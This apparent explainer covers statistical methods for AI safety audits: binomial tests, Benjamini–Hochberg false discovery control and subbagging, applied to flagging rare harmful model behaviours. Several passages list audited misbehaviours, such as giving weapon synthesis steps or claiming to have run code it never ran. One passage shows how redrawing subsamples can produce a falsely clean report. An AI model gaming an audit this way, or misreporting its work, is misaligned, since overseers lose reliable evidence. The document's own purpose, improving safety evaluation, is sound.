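# Subbagging small safety-evaluation batches: can rare harmful behaviours be flagged with a controlled false discovery rate?

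## What does it mean to test a model for many rare behaviours at once?

Subbagging, short for "subsample aggregating", repeats one analysis on many random subsamples of a dataset and combines the results. Statisticians have proposed it for problems with many simultaneous tests, each too weak to rely on alone. A safety audit of a large language model can pose a similar problem. The auditor has a list of perhaps hundreds of things the model should not do, such as giving synthesis instructions for a nerve agent, encouraging self-harm, or claiming to have run code it never ran. Each happens rarely, and the auditor can run only a modest number of prompts for each. With a list that long, some harmless items will look bad by chance. Whether subbagging can identify the truly bad ones without wrongly flagging too many others depends on statistics developed before language models.

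### From "too often" to a null hypothesis

For an auditor, a behaviour is a pattern of model output that occurs at some rate over a stated distribution of prompts, so one alarming transcript is not enough to establish one. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases, which are single examples, from failure modes, which are claims about what the model tends to do. They define a behaviour through a null hypothesis, the default claim that a statistical test can reject. One of their null hypotheses is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time.

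The safety version has the same form but a much smaller number. The null hypothesis is that, over this distribution of prompts, the model gives synthesis instructions in at most 1 response in 10,000. That number is the tolerance rate, the highest the auditor accepts. If the evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough, the auditor rejects it and flags the behaviour.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the tolerance. Ordinary conversations and adversarial prompts will give different rates of harmful responses, and both rates differ from the chance that one fixed prompt draws a harmful response on a given try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this fixed-prompt probability in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by putting 313 harmful queries to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries when sampled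 once per query, and to 74% at least once when sampled 10,000 times per query. The researchers care about such small probabilities because a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day at a million queries a day, and people now send language models billions of queries daily.

The choice of tolerance is a policy decision. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reserves the top grade of its AILuminate safety benchmark for systems with under 0.1% violating responses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic and found rates of roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns. One category, "calculator hacking", in which the model calls web search as if it were a calculator, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4.

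In a plausible example, an auditor has 200 behaviours to check and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 for each. Unknown to the auditor, ten of them occur at 1 in 1,000, ten times the tolerance. The other 190 are exactly at tolerance, which is acceptable but leaves no margin. For each behaviour, the auditor draws 200 prompts and collects one response to each, and a grader (a person or another model) decides which responses show the behaviour. Each response the grader picks out is called a hit, and the 200 prompts with their responses are called a batch. One batch per behaviour makes 40,000 responses in total. The rate being tested is the rate of hits, so it reflects any mistakes the grader makes.

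### One batch of 200 prompts

If the responses are independent and the rate stays fixed, the number of hits in a batch follows a binomial distribution. *Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) states the same two conditions for contraband detectors. Its test rejects the claim that the failure rate is at or below the limit when the number of failures exceeds a critical value.

An auditor would usually report the same test as a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least as many hits as the batch showed if the true rate were exactly the tolerance rate. For n prompts, tolerance t and k hits, it is the sum of C(n, j) tʲ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ʲ over all j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j responses out of n. The null hypothesis also covers rates below tolerance, but those make k or more hits less likely, so the calculation at tolerance gives the largest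 probability under the null hypothesis. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it is at most c with probability at most c, for any number c (Hemerik, 2026, *Multiple Testing*).

The exact binomial sum is worth computing here because the batches are too small for the normal approximation that quality engineers often use instead. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives the rule of thumb that the sample size times the tolerated rate should be at least 5 for the approximation to be used. At a tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000, that requires 50,000 prompts, whereas a batch of 200 gives a product of only 0.02.

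| Hits in a batch of 200 | Chance for a behaviour at tolerance (this is also the p-value) | Chance for a behaviour at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.98% | 18.1% |
| 2 or more | 0.0196% | 1.75% |
| 3 or more | 0.00013% | 0.11% |

A bad behaviour produces no hits with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Two hits would be excellent evidence, since a bad behaviour is nearly 90 times as likely to produce them as one at tolerance, but even a bad behaviour rarely does. The power of a test is the probability that it flags a behaviour whose rate is above tolerance. In this example, a test that flags at the first hit has a power of 18%, and one that requires two hits has a power of 1.75%.

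A clean batch does not show that a model lacks a harmful behaviour. Hemerik states that a tester who does not reject a null hypothesis makes no claim at all. NIST gives the example of 200 silicon wafers, 26 of them defective, from a process whose defect rate used to be at most 10%. The observed rate of 13% is higher, but the difference is not statistically significant. The handbook concludes that the new process may be worse, but that showing this would take more evidence.

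A batch with no harmful responses rules out little. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval to harmful outputs. If none of n responses is harmful, the upper end of the interval is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where 1 − α is the confidence level. For 200 responses and 95% confidence, the upper end is 1.8%, more than 180 times the tolerance.

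Conversely, showing that a behaviour's rate is below a low limit takes about 30,000 responses without a single hit for each behaviour, or six million for the whole list, according to Gilliam and colleagues' formula for the number of clean trials needed, log(1 − confidence) / log(1 − limit). The same arithmetic applies to *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a study at OpenAI. Its roughly 100,000 regenerated conversations per model gave a 95% chance of at least one hit only for behaviours with a rate of 0.003% or more.

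### What "controlled false alarms" can mean

An auditor's promise to hold false alarms to 5% may mean any of several things, and the differences are large when the auditor tests for many behaviours.

The weakest guarantee is that each test, taken separately, has at most a 5% chance of flagging a behaviour that is within tolerance. In the example, a single hit is enough for a flag at this level, because its p-value is 0.0198. The 190 behaviours within tolerance each have a 2% chance of being flagged, well below the 5% limit, but together they produce 3.8 false flags on average. There are only 1.8 correct flags on average, so about two flags in three are wrong. In *Large-Scale Hypothesis Testing and False-Discovery Rates*, Efron and Hastie call the ease of being fooled the most troubling fact about large-scale testing. They give the example of 100 tests at the 5% level, which yield about five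 "significant" results when there is nothing to find.

A much stricter guarantee limits the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false flag anywhere in the audit. For m independent tests, each with false-alarm probability a, this rate is 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ when every null hypothesis is true. If 200 behaviours are all at tolerance and a single hit is enough to flag one, the rate is 98%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so keeping the familywise rate to 5% here means flagging a behaviour only if its p-value is 0.00025 or less. The correction reduces power, and the loss grows with the number of behaviours tested.

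Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed measuring false flags as a proportion of all flags. Suppose an audit flags R behaviours, and V of them are within tolerance. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero if the audit flags nothing. The auditor cannot observe the FDP because V is unknown. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the FDP over repetitions of the whole audit, and a procedure can keep this average below a chosen level. Screening was one of the uses Benjamini and Hochberg had in mind. A laboratory that screens chemicals for possible drugs can accept some false leads, but too many burden the second, confirmatory stage. An audit whose flagged behaviours go on to closer investigation is in much the same position.

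If every behaviour is within tolerance, every flag is false. The FDP is then 1 if there is any flag and 0 otherwise, so the FDR equals the chance of any flag, which is the familywise error rate. A 10% FDR guarantee therefore means that an audit of a model with no behaviour above tolerance has at most a 10% chance of flagging anything. When some behaviours are above tolerance, the FDR can be well below the familywise error rate, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can flag more behaviours than one that controls the familywise error rate.

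The FDR is an average over audits, though, so a 10% FDR still allows more than 10% of the flags in a single audit to be false. Hemerik asks readers to prove, as an exercise, that the FDP reaches a level γ with probability at most FDR/γ. At an FDR of 10%, half or more of the flags could therefore be false in up to one audit in five.

V/R does not count missed behaviours, so an auditor who never flags anything has an FDR of zero, whatever the model does. Because a miss is often the more serious mistake in a safety audit, any FDR figure needs to be reported with a power figure.

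### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on a single batch

The rule that Benjamini and Hochberg gave for controlling the FDR, now known as BH, is short. For m behaviours and a target q:

1. Compute a p-value for each behaviour and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with i × q/m.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Flag that behaviour and every behaviour with a smaller p-value. If there is no such i, flag nothing.

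Benjamini and Hochberg's (BH) worked example is a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons and a target of 5%. Three comparisons pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, is for the reduction in deaths. It misses the Bonferroni threshold but is below its BH threshold of 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.013. All the larger p-values are above their own BH thresholds, so BH yields four discoveries.

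Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure (BH) keeps the FDR at or below q when the tests are independent, and later work extended the proof to certain kinds of positive dependence. BH can flag many more effects than familywise methods do. In a study of 6,033 genes that Efron and Hastie analyse, BH at 10% flags 28 genes, while a familywise method at the same level flags 7.

In the audit, however, with 200 behaviours and a 10% target, the BH thresholds start at 0.0005 and rise by 0.0005 with each rank. A behaviour with two hits has a p-value of 0.000196 and passes even at rank 1. A behaviour with one hit has a p-value of 0.0198, which passes only at rank 40 or beyond. At least 40 of the 200 behaviours would need a hit in the same round of batches, and on average fewer than six have one. In practice, then, only behaviours with two or more hits are flagged, and the power is the 1.75%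 shown in the table. Bonferroni at 10% would flag the same behaviours, so BH's more lenient thresholds add no power here.

If the tests are independent, about 81% of such audits flag nothing. The tests find an average of 0.17 of the ten bad behaviours per audit. The FDR is about 3.4%, well below the target, largely because each audit with no flags counts as zero in the average. Among audits that flag something, the average share of false flags is about 17%. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling this conditional figure instead, but showed that this cannot work because when every null hypothesis is true, the false share among audits with a flag is always 1.

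An auditor could run more prompts. Twenty batches per behaviour make 4,000 responses for each behaviour and 800,000 in all. In 4,000 responses, a bad behaviour gives four hits on average, compared with 0.4 for a behaviour at the tolerated rate. But those hits are spread over twenty small batches, each of which would most likely produce no flag by itself. Can the auditor combine the batches and still control the false discovery rate?

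## How does subbagging work, and what does it improve?

Subbagging offers one way to combine the batches. The auditor ignores the boundaries between the twenty batches, puts all 4,000 responses for a behaviour into one pool, and analyses many random samples from that pool. Bühlmann, in *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods*, sets out the algorithm. For a dataset of n observations it runs as follows:

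1. Choose a subsample size m smaller than n (often half of n) and a number of subsamples B, such as 50 or 100.
2. Draw m observations at random without replacement, so that no observation appears twice in the same subsample.
3. Run the procedure on that subsample as if it were the whole dataset, and record the output.
4. Put everything back and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B outputs, then average them.

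If the procedure gives a yes or a no, the average is the share of subsamples that gave a yes, and a majority vote turns that share into a single answer. In theory, the average runs over every possible subsample of size m. The number of possible subsamples of 2,000 from 4,000 responses has more than 1,200 digits, so subbagging uses B random draws instead. A larger B brings the result closer to the theoretical average but doesn't change that average, which depends on m.

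Subbagging is a variant of bagging ("bootstrap aggregating"), which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996 to improve predictions. In bagging, each sample consists of n observations drawn with replacement from a dataset of n, so some observations appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. Bühlmann lists Breiman's results for seven classification problems, in which bagging cut the error of decision trees by 20% to 47%.

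Bühlmann and Yu proposed smaller subsamples as an alternative to full-size bootstrap samples in a May 2000 report, *Explaining Bagging*, and studied them in *Analyzing Bagging* (2002). Smaller samples need less computing and, for decision trees, make the mathematics easier, with little loss of accuracy. In a simulation with 100 observations and a tree with a single split, bagging reduced the mean squared error by 56% and half-size subsamples reduced it by 59%. In *Observations on Bagging*, Buja and Stuetzle give a rule for matching the two kinds of sampling, under which subsamples of half the data correspond to ordinary full-size bootstrap samples.

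Subbagging also differs from splitting the data into disjoint parts, as the audit's original batches do. Each response belongs to exactly one batch, so if the responses are independent, the twenty batch results are too. Random subsamples overlap, and two random halves of the pool have about 1,000 of their 2,000 responses in common. Small subsamples overlap less but can miss some responses altogether. If the auditor replaced the twenty batches with twenty random subsamples of 200, about 36% of the responses would never enter the analysis, which is too much data to lose when a bad behaviour produces only four hits on average.

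### Smoothing a threshold

Subbagging does not improve some procedures, including the hit rate, which is linear, meaning that each response adds a fixed contribution. Every response appears equally often across all possible subsamples, so the average of the subsample hit rates equals the hit rate of the full dataset. With four hits in 4,000 responses, half-size subsamples contain anywhere from zero to four hits, but the average is two in 2,000, the same 0.1%. With a finite B, the auditor gets 0.1% plus some random noise.

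A yes/no verdict is not linear. Suppose the procedure flags a behaviour when a subsample of 2,000 responses contains at least two hits. The share of subsamples that produce a flag then depends on the total number of hits in the pool:

| Hits in all 4,000 responses | Share of half-size subsamples with two or more hits |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 6 | 89% |

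With a fixed cutoff on the full dataset, a single extra hit can change the result from "no flag" to "flag". Subbagging instead uses the share of subsamples in which the behaviour is flagged. This share rises in steps as hits increase, so a behaviour near the cutoff gets an intermediate score.

Bühlmann and Yu work out the general case of bagging a rule that compares a sample mean with a threshold. Let c be the distance from the true mean to the threshold, in standard errors, and let Z be the random error of the sample mean in the same units. In large samples, the ordinary rule outputs 1 if Z ≤ c and 0 otherwise. The bagged rule outputs Φ(c − Z), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, a smooth S-shaped curve. If the true mean is exactly at the threshold, the ordinary rule outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. The bagged output is spread evenly between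 0 and 1, which reduces the variance by a factor of three, to 1/12.

In this calculation, bagging reduces the mean squared error only when the threshold is within about 2.3 standard errors of the true mean. The gain comes from removing jumps. Bühlmann and Yu also find that bagging changes almost nothing for MARS, a regression method whose output has a kink where a decision tree's would have a jump.

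One of their examples is closer to an audit. An analyst estimates an effect, keeps the estimate if it is significant at the 5% level, and otherwise sets it to zero. Bagging reduces the estimation error substantially when the true effect is between one and three standard errors, but increases it slightly when there is no effect. Estimation error is different from false alarms, but the increase occurs when the null hypothesis is true, as it is for 190 of the 200 behaviours in the running example.

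The subsample size m controls the amount of smoothing. Small subsamples give a low variance but a large bias, and Bühlmann and Yu advise against letting m become a vanishing fraction of the full sample size n. For example, with four hits in the pool, 69% of subsamples of 2,000 contain the two or more hits that the table's rule requires, but only 1.4% of subsamples of 200 do.

### How overlap limits the gain

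The B subsamples all come from the same 4,000 responses, so they are not independent. Averaging them therefore does not divide the variance by B, and an auditor cannot reach any desired precision just by drawing more subsamples. Bühlmann and Yu show that the variance of the full subbagged average is at most m/n times the variance from one subsample. For a mean, it is exactly m/n times, which equals the variance of the ordinary full-sample mean.

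Using finitely many random subsamples adds some variance. Zou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Subbagging Estimation for Massive Data*, calculated that when each subsample is a small fraction of the data, the variance of a subbagged mean is roughly 1 + n/(mB) times the full-sample variance, where n is the full sample size, m is the subsample size and B is the number of subsamples. Twenty random subsamples of 200 would therefore give a hit rate with about twice the variance of the plain rate over all 4,000 responses. With 2,000 such subsamples the excess falls to about 1%, but adding more never takes the variance below that of the full sample.

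Non-linear procedures can do better than halving the variance of a half-size subsample. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging*, show by how much, for independent data and any procedure that does not depend on the order of the observations. They split the procedure's output into parts that depend on single observations, on pairs, on triples and so on. If V_c is the part of one subsample's variance that comes from groups of c observations, the variance after subbagging is

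γ₁V₁ + γ₂V₂ + … + γ_mV_m, with γ_c = (m/n) × ((m − 1)/(n − 1)) × … × ((m − c + 1)/(n − c + 1)).

The factor γ_c is the probability that a subsample contains c particular observations. For half-size subsamples, it is exactly 1/2 for single observations, just under 1/4 for pairs and just under 1/8 for triples. So averaging mostly removes the variance that comes from unusual combinations of observations.

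The two-hit rule shows both effects. For a bad behaviour, with a rate of 1 in 1,000, the verdict from one half-size subsample has a variance of 0.241, while the average over all such subsamples has a variance of 0.084, about 35% as much. Roughly three fifths of the original variance came from single responses, and averaging only halves that part. It removes nearly nine tenths of the rest, which came from combinations of responses.

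### A stability guarantee without assumptions

Variance describes how much a procedure's output would change with fresh data. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) instead defines stability in terms of small changes to the existing data. A procedure is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every possible dataset of size n, deleting one observation at random and rerunning the procedure changes the output by more than ε with probability at most δ.

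They prove that subbagging makes any procedure with outputs between 0 and 1 stable in this sense. For subsamples of half the data, the condition is

δε² ≥ 1/(4(n − 1)).

With n = 4,000 and δ = 5%, ε is about 0.035, so for at least 95% of the responses, deleting that one response moves the averaged output by no more than 3.5 percentage points. The theorem holds wherever the data came from, whether or not the observations are independent, and however the procedure works internally. The proof relies on the outputs lying between 0 and 1, which limits their variance across subsamples to at most 1/4. That is too little variance for many observations to each have a large influence.

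This version of the theorem applies to the average over all subsamples. For an average over B random subsamples, a second theorem adds √((2/B) log(4/δ′)) to ε and δ′ to δ. With 100 subsamples and δ′ = 5%, the addition to ε is 0.30, far larger than the original 0.035. Keeping the total ε to 0.07, with δ at 10%, takes about 7,000 subsamples. Soloff and colleagues describe a B of the same order as n as typically unrealistic.

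The noise from a finite B can matter in practice. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested subbagging on models that assign causes of death from interviews with relatives. Subbagging made unstable classifiers considerably more stable, but it could make already stable ones less stable, because the random choice of subsamples added variation.

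For rare behaviours the theorem has a more basic weakness. A δ of 5% exempts 200 of the 4,000 responses, and a bad behaviour produces only about four hits, so the hits can all be exempt. If the pool contains three hits, deleting one lowers the share in the table from 50% to 25%, which the guarantee allows. The plain rule "flag at three hits in 4,000" already meets the definition without subbagging, since deleting any of the other 3,997 responses leaves the verdict unchanged.

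A guarantee that covered every response would be more useful here, but it is much weaker. Soloff and colleagues show that the most influential observation can move the subbagged output by as much as m/n, which is one half for half-size subsamples, and that no smaller bound holds for every procedure. An auditor could lower this bound by choosing a small m, but the subsamples would then rarely contain two hits.

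An audit must still turn the share into a decision. Edelhertz and colleagues distinguish stable scores from stable selections, and the first do not always produce the second. In the example, flagging a behaviour when at least half of the subsamples flag it is the same as flagging it at three hits in the pool, so the vote restores the hard threshold that averaging had smoothed out. One remedy they examine, the "inflated argmax", returns more than one answer in close cases. For an audit, this would mean a third verdict, "undecided", for behaviours near the cutoff.

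### Stability is not validity

Subbagging's stability guarantee does not limit false alarms. A procedure is valid if its error rate stays within the promised limit, but the stability theorem involves neither an error rate nor a null hypothesis. An auditor who flags all 200 behaviours regardless of the data has a perfectly stable procedure with 100% power, but 95% of the flags are false. Never flagging anything is just as stable, but has no power.

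Subbagging does not necessarily increase power. Each test uses only a subsample, so it is less powerful than a test on the full pool. Averaging the results may recover the lost power or add more, depending on the procedure and the cutoff for the final decision.

A related method shows what it takes to get from stability to error control. In stability selection, an analyst runs a method for picking out important variables on many half-size subsamples and keeps the variables that it selects in at least a share π of them. Bühlmann argues that this kind of aggregation can increase power, and gives a bound on the errors. If the method picks at most q of d variables each time, and π is above one half, the expected number of false selections is at most

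q² / ((2π − 1)d).

With 200 candidates, ten picks per subsample and π = 90%, the expected number of false selections is at most 0.625. This bound holds only if the selection method does better than random guessing and the variables satisfy an exchangeability condition (roughly, that the irrelevant ones are interchangeable), which Bühlmann calls rather restrictive. Behaviours with different prompts and base rates would not obviously meet it. The bound also limits the number of false selections rather than the false discovery rate. Showing that subbagging a set of tests keeps that rate controlled would need a separate proof.

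### Reused data and repeated draws

*Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (Dale, Rodu and colleagues, 2026) studies how reusing data across many valid tests affects their errors when every null hypothesis is true. The expected number of false alarms is the number of tests times the error rate of each, however much data the tests share, but sharing data does affect the variance.

If an audit runs 200 tests that each have a 5% chance of a false flag, it produces ten false flags on average. If the tests are independent, the standard deviation is about three, so most audits have between four and sixteen. If the tests are perfectly correlated, 95% of audits have no false flags and the other 5% have 200. The familywise error rate is lowest when the tests are perfectly correlated, at 5%, because it counts an audit with 200 false flags the same as an audit with one. Dale and colleagues take this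 as a reason not to use the familywise error rate to manage risk across many studies.

The paper's main example compares each of ten treatments with one shared control group, with 10,000 observations in every group. When all ten comparisons use the whole control group, the number of false alarms has a variance of 1.083. Giving each comparison its own 1,000 controls reduces the variance to 0.475, the same as for independent tests, but someone must then keep track of who has used which data. If each investigator instead draws 1,000 observations per group at random, without consulting the others, the variance is at most 10% higher than for independent tests.

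Subbagging removes this benefit, which comes from using different data for different tests. If an auditor scores one pool of responses for several behaviours and subbags each test over the whole pool, every test uses nearly every response. Dale and colleagues also warn that their approach may not suit rare diseases or uncommon exposures, where there may be too little data to divide. Behaviours that occur once in a thousand responses present the same problem.

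An analyst can also manipulate the result by redrawing the random subsamples. Suppose an auditor flags a behaviour when at least 60% of 50 half-size subsamples contain two or more hits. With three hits in the pool, the true share is 50%, so the behaviour should not be flagged, but about one set of 50 subsamples in ten reaches 60% by luck. Someone who may redraw up to ten times and keep the preferred result can get a flag about two times in three. A developer who wants a clean report can likewise redraw until the behaviour is not flagged. Dale and colleagues propose that investigators report the random seed (the number that determines which subsamples the computer draws), and that this seed be randomly drawn, timestamped and open to public verification. In an audit, the seed, m, B and the cutoff would all have to be public before anyone grades the responses, because freely choosing any of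 them is another way to change the result. A large B also helps. With 5,000 subsamples, the share in this example would rarely be more than 1.5 percentage points from 50%.

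## Does subbagging a set of tests keep its false discovery rate?

Nobody has proved that subbagging a set of tests keeps its false discovery rate. The idea of subbagging a whole set of tests comes from *Bagging Multiple Comparisons from Microarray Data* (Politis, 2008), which deals with gene expression studies. Such a study may run thousands of tests, one per gene, on far fewer patients. Politis reports that bagging and subbagging significantly increase the number of real effects found but slightly raise the false discovery rate. The evidence comes from simulations and an analysis of a well-known prostate cancer dataset, and no theorem limits how large the rise can be.

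Combining the lists from different batches makes sense because different batches find different bad behaviours. When power is low, two laboratories can run the same study and publish lists with no gene in common, even if both lists are mostly right. In the running example, a batch of 200 prompts flags a given bad behaviour with probability 1.75%, so a second batch will repeat a correct flag only 1.75% of the time. An auditor who dropped every flag that failed to replicate would lose nearly all the correct ones.

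An analyst with a single dataset can't repeat the study, so subsamples take the place of repeats. The analyst runs the tests on the full data and on each subsample, then merges the resulting lists of discoveries by a voting rule. The most generous rule is the union, which keeps anything that appears on any list. A stricter rule requires two votes. An intermediate rule gives the full-data list two votes, so every discovery on it stays, whether correct or false, and any other discovery needs votes from at least two subsamples.

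The choice of subsamples matters too. In balanced subsampling, every observation appears in the same number of subsamples. Politis found that one version, "maximum contrast" subbagging, had about the same power as bagging and significantly fewer false discoveries. The name suggests subsamples that overlap as little as possible, so two half-size subsamples would share no observations. Bradic (2013), in *Randomized maximum-contrast selection*, uses the term in this sense.

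### The false discovery rate of a union

A short calculation makes the union look safe. Take K lists with R flags each, and suppose a share q of each list is false, so that each list has qR false flags. Suppose also that anything found twice is real. Then no two lists share a false flag, and the union contains all KqR of them. If the union has U distinct flags, its false share is

KqR / U.

If the lists don't overlap, U is KR and the false share is q, the same as for one list. Overlap raises the false share, because correct flags shared between lists count only once while the false ones all count. In the extreme case, every list contains the same correct flags and the false share becomes Kq / (1 + (K − 1)q). For lists with 10% false flags, that is 18% with two lists and 69% with twenty. By this formula, a union raises the false share least when the tests are so weak that their lists hardly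 overlap, which is the case subbagging is meant for.

The formula treats q and R as fixed numbers, but in a low-powered study they vary a great deal. *Finite-Sample FDR Control for Greedy Aggregation over Networks* (Pournaderi, 2026) illustrates the effect with ten sites that each test one true null hypothesis at the 5% level. Every site has an FDR of 5% and the lists can't overlap, so the formula gives 5% for the union. But every flag is false, so the union's actual FDR is the probability that it contains at least one flag, which is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

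The union rule fails in the same way on the running example. Each of the twenty batches has its own prompts, so the lists are independent. BH at 10% flags a behaviour in a batch when it has two or more hits, and the FDR of one list is about 3.4%. Over twenty batches, a bad behaviour has a 1 − (1 − 0.01746)²⁰, or 29.7%, probability of appearing on at least one list, while a behaviour at tolerance has a 0.39% probability. On average, the union contains 3.0 of the ten bad behaviours and 0.74 of the 190 acceptable ones.

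The exact FDR of this union is 18.6%, nearly twice the 10% target. The formula gives less than 4% because the many empty lists lower the average false share to 3.4%, although a much larger share of the flags are false. If the auditor instead divides the average number of false flags per list (0.037) by the average number of flags per list (0.212), the false share is 17.6%. With that value, the formula gives 20%, close to the exact FDR.

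More batches make it worse. With 100 batches, the union would contain an average of 8.3 bad behaviours and 3.7 acceptable ones. There can be at most ten correct flags, but false flags accumulate until, after enough batches, all 200 behaviours are on the list.

Pournaderi shows the same accumulation in a simulated monitoring network with an FDR target of 20%. Two large sites have 1,000 hypotheses each, of which 30% are real effects, and every other site has 20 hypotheses with no real effects. Each site runs BH on its own data. With only the two large sites, the FDR of the combined list is 14%. It passes the target at around 150 small sites and reaches 33% at 600. A small site seldom flags anything, but every flag it raises is false, and these flags add up across 600 sites. The sites all test different hypotheses. Repeated batches have a further problem because they test the same 200 behaviours,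 so a new batch's correct flags repeat earlier ones while its false flags are mostly new.

An analyst can keep the FDR of a union of K lists at or below q by running each list at a target of q/K. The union has at most as many false flags as all the lists together, and at least as many flags as any one of them, so its false discovery proportion can't exceed the sum of the lists' proportions.

Dividing the target among batches reduces power. In the audit, each batch would have a target of 0.5%, so in practice a behaviour would need three hits in a batch of 200. The twenty batches together would find 0.22 of the ten bad behaviours. In Pournaderi's simulation, dividing the target equally among the sites reduces power to below 0.15. Dividing it in proportion to the number of hypotheses at each site works much better there, but power still falls from 0.85 to 0.58 as the number of small sites grows.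 Such weights don't help when the batches are of equal size.

The two-vote rule, on the other hand, makes very few false flags when batches are independent. A behaviour at tolerance has about a 7 in a million chance of getting onto two of the twenty lists, so an audit with 190 such behaviours would make this mistake about once in 700 audits. "Anything found twice is real" is close to true here. But bad behaviours rarely get two votes either, so the rule finds only 0.47 of the ten on average.

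### Subsamples share their false discoveries

Because the subsamples overlap, a second vote gives much less protection against false flags than it would if they were independent. Suppose that three of the 4,000 responses for an acceptable behaviour are hits by chance. A random half of the responses contains all three about one time in eight, so if the auditor draws 100 halves and flags a behaviour at three hits, this false flag appears on about twelve lists. The repeats add no evidence about whether the behaviour is above tolerance, because they all come from the same three responses.

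We can calculate the effect on the running example exactly. With all 4,000 responses per behaviour, BH in practice flags any behaviour with four or more hits. For each half of 2,000 responses, we use a fixed cutoff of three hits to keep the calculation simple. That cutoff corresponds to a p-value of 0.00115, which BH would flag once three behaviours reached it.

| Rule | Bad behaviours found (of 10) | False flags (of 190) | FDR |
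|---|---|---|---|
| BH on all 4,000 responses | 5.7 | 0.15 | 2.3% |
| One random half | 3.2 | 0.22 | 5.7% |
| Union of two disjoint halves | 5.4 | 0.44 | 6.8% |
| Union of 100 random halves | 7.6 | 1.5 | 15% |
| Two votes among 100 random halves | 7.6 | 1.5 | 15% |

The last two rows are the same because a behaviour with three hits almost never gets fewer than two votes out of 100. Giving the original list double weight also gives the same result, since everything on that list has at least four hits. In effect, all three rules flag any behaviour with at least three hits in the full 4,000 responses.

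Subbagging increases power here, from 5.7 bad behaviours flagged to 7.6, but the auditor could get exactly the same list without subsampling by lowering the cutoff on the full data from four hits to three. Three hits in 4,000 give a p-value of 0.0079, and BH at 10% would flag a behaviour with that p-value only if at least 16 behaviours had p-values that low. The union flags behaviours with three hits even when this condition isn't met.

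The two disjoint halves do much better. They are independent, the same acceptable behaviour almost never reaches three hits in both, and the lists are seldom empty. The union formula gives the exact answer for them, 6.8%, but for 100 overlapping halves it gives 217%, which is impossible for a proportion. The better result for disjoint halves fits Politis's finding that maximum contrast subbagging makes fewer false discoveries than bagging, if the name means what it seems to. Plain BH on the full data still beats the two halves on both counts.

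Bagging has its own problem with rare events, because the same hit can enter a bootstrap sample several times. A single hit among 4,000 responses appears four or more times in about 1.9% of bootstrap samples. With a cutoff of four hits and 100 bootstrap samples, the union would therefore flag most behaviours that had even one hit. About 63 of the 190 acceptable behaviours have at least one, so there would be around 55 false flags and fewer than ten correct ones. Duplicates do less damage in gene-expression data, where measurements are continuous, but an auditor counting rare failures should sample without replacement.

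Choosing the voting rule after seeing the lists would add another bias. Pournaderi examines an earlier method that groups p-values into intervals, picks the fullest intervals, and then uses the same counts to estimate how many of the discoveries are false. The method is more likely to pick intervals that are full by chance, so its estimate is too low. In the network simulation, it had an FDR between 0.21 and 0.26 against a target of 0.20. An auditor who tried the union, then two votes, then three, and kept the most plausible-looking list would similarly favour lists that look plausible by chance.

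### Averaging p-values instead of lists

Mercaldo and Blume (2017), in *Bagged Empirical Null p-values*, average the p-values instead of merging lists. They combine bagging with an "empirical null", which is a null distribution estimated from the bulk of the observed statistics instead of taken from theory. The analyst can estimate it this way if most of the hypotheses are null, and doing so can correct for correlations and for variables missing from the model.

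For each bootstrap sample, the method fits several regression models to every gene, estimates the empirical null for each model, and computes p-values from it. It then picks the best-fitting model for each gene and averages that gene's p-values over the samples. The analyst flags genes that have a low average p-value and a good average fit.

To test this, Mercaldo and Blume took 3,172 genes from a leukaemia dataset that showed little or no association with the type of leukaemia, and gave 30 of them an artificial one. These are the median results for some of the methods, with a cutoff of 0.05 each time:

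| Method | Real associations found (of 30) | False discoveries | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH | 8 | 8 | 47% |
| Bagged BH | 16 | 11 | 42% |
| Bagged empirical-null p-values | 16 | 12 | 43% |
| Bagged empirical-null p-values with BH | 8 | 0 | 0% |

Bagging BH doubles the number of real associations found and slightly lowers the false share, which looks better than Politis's result. But 42% of its discoveries are false at a nominal level of 5%, which is hard to square with the paper's description of its approach as "maintaining error-rate control". Ordinary BH is just as far off in this simulation, so bagging neither caused the failure nor fixed it. Adding both the empirical null and BH removes the false discoveries but brings the number of real ones back down to eight.

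It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from averaging. The bagged methods selected from eight regression models, while the unbagged ones used only the simplest. Many of the artificial associations involved interactions that the simplest model leaves out. An unbagged method with the same choice of models would have been a fairer comparison.

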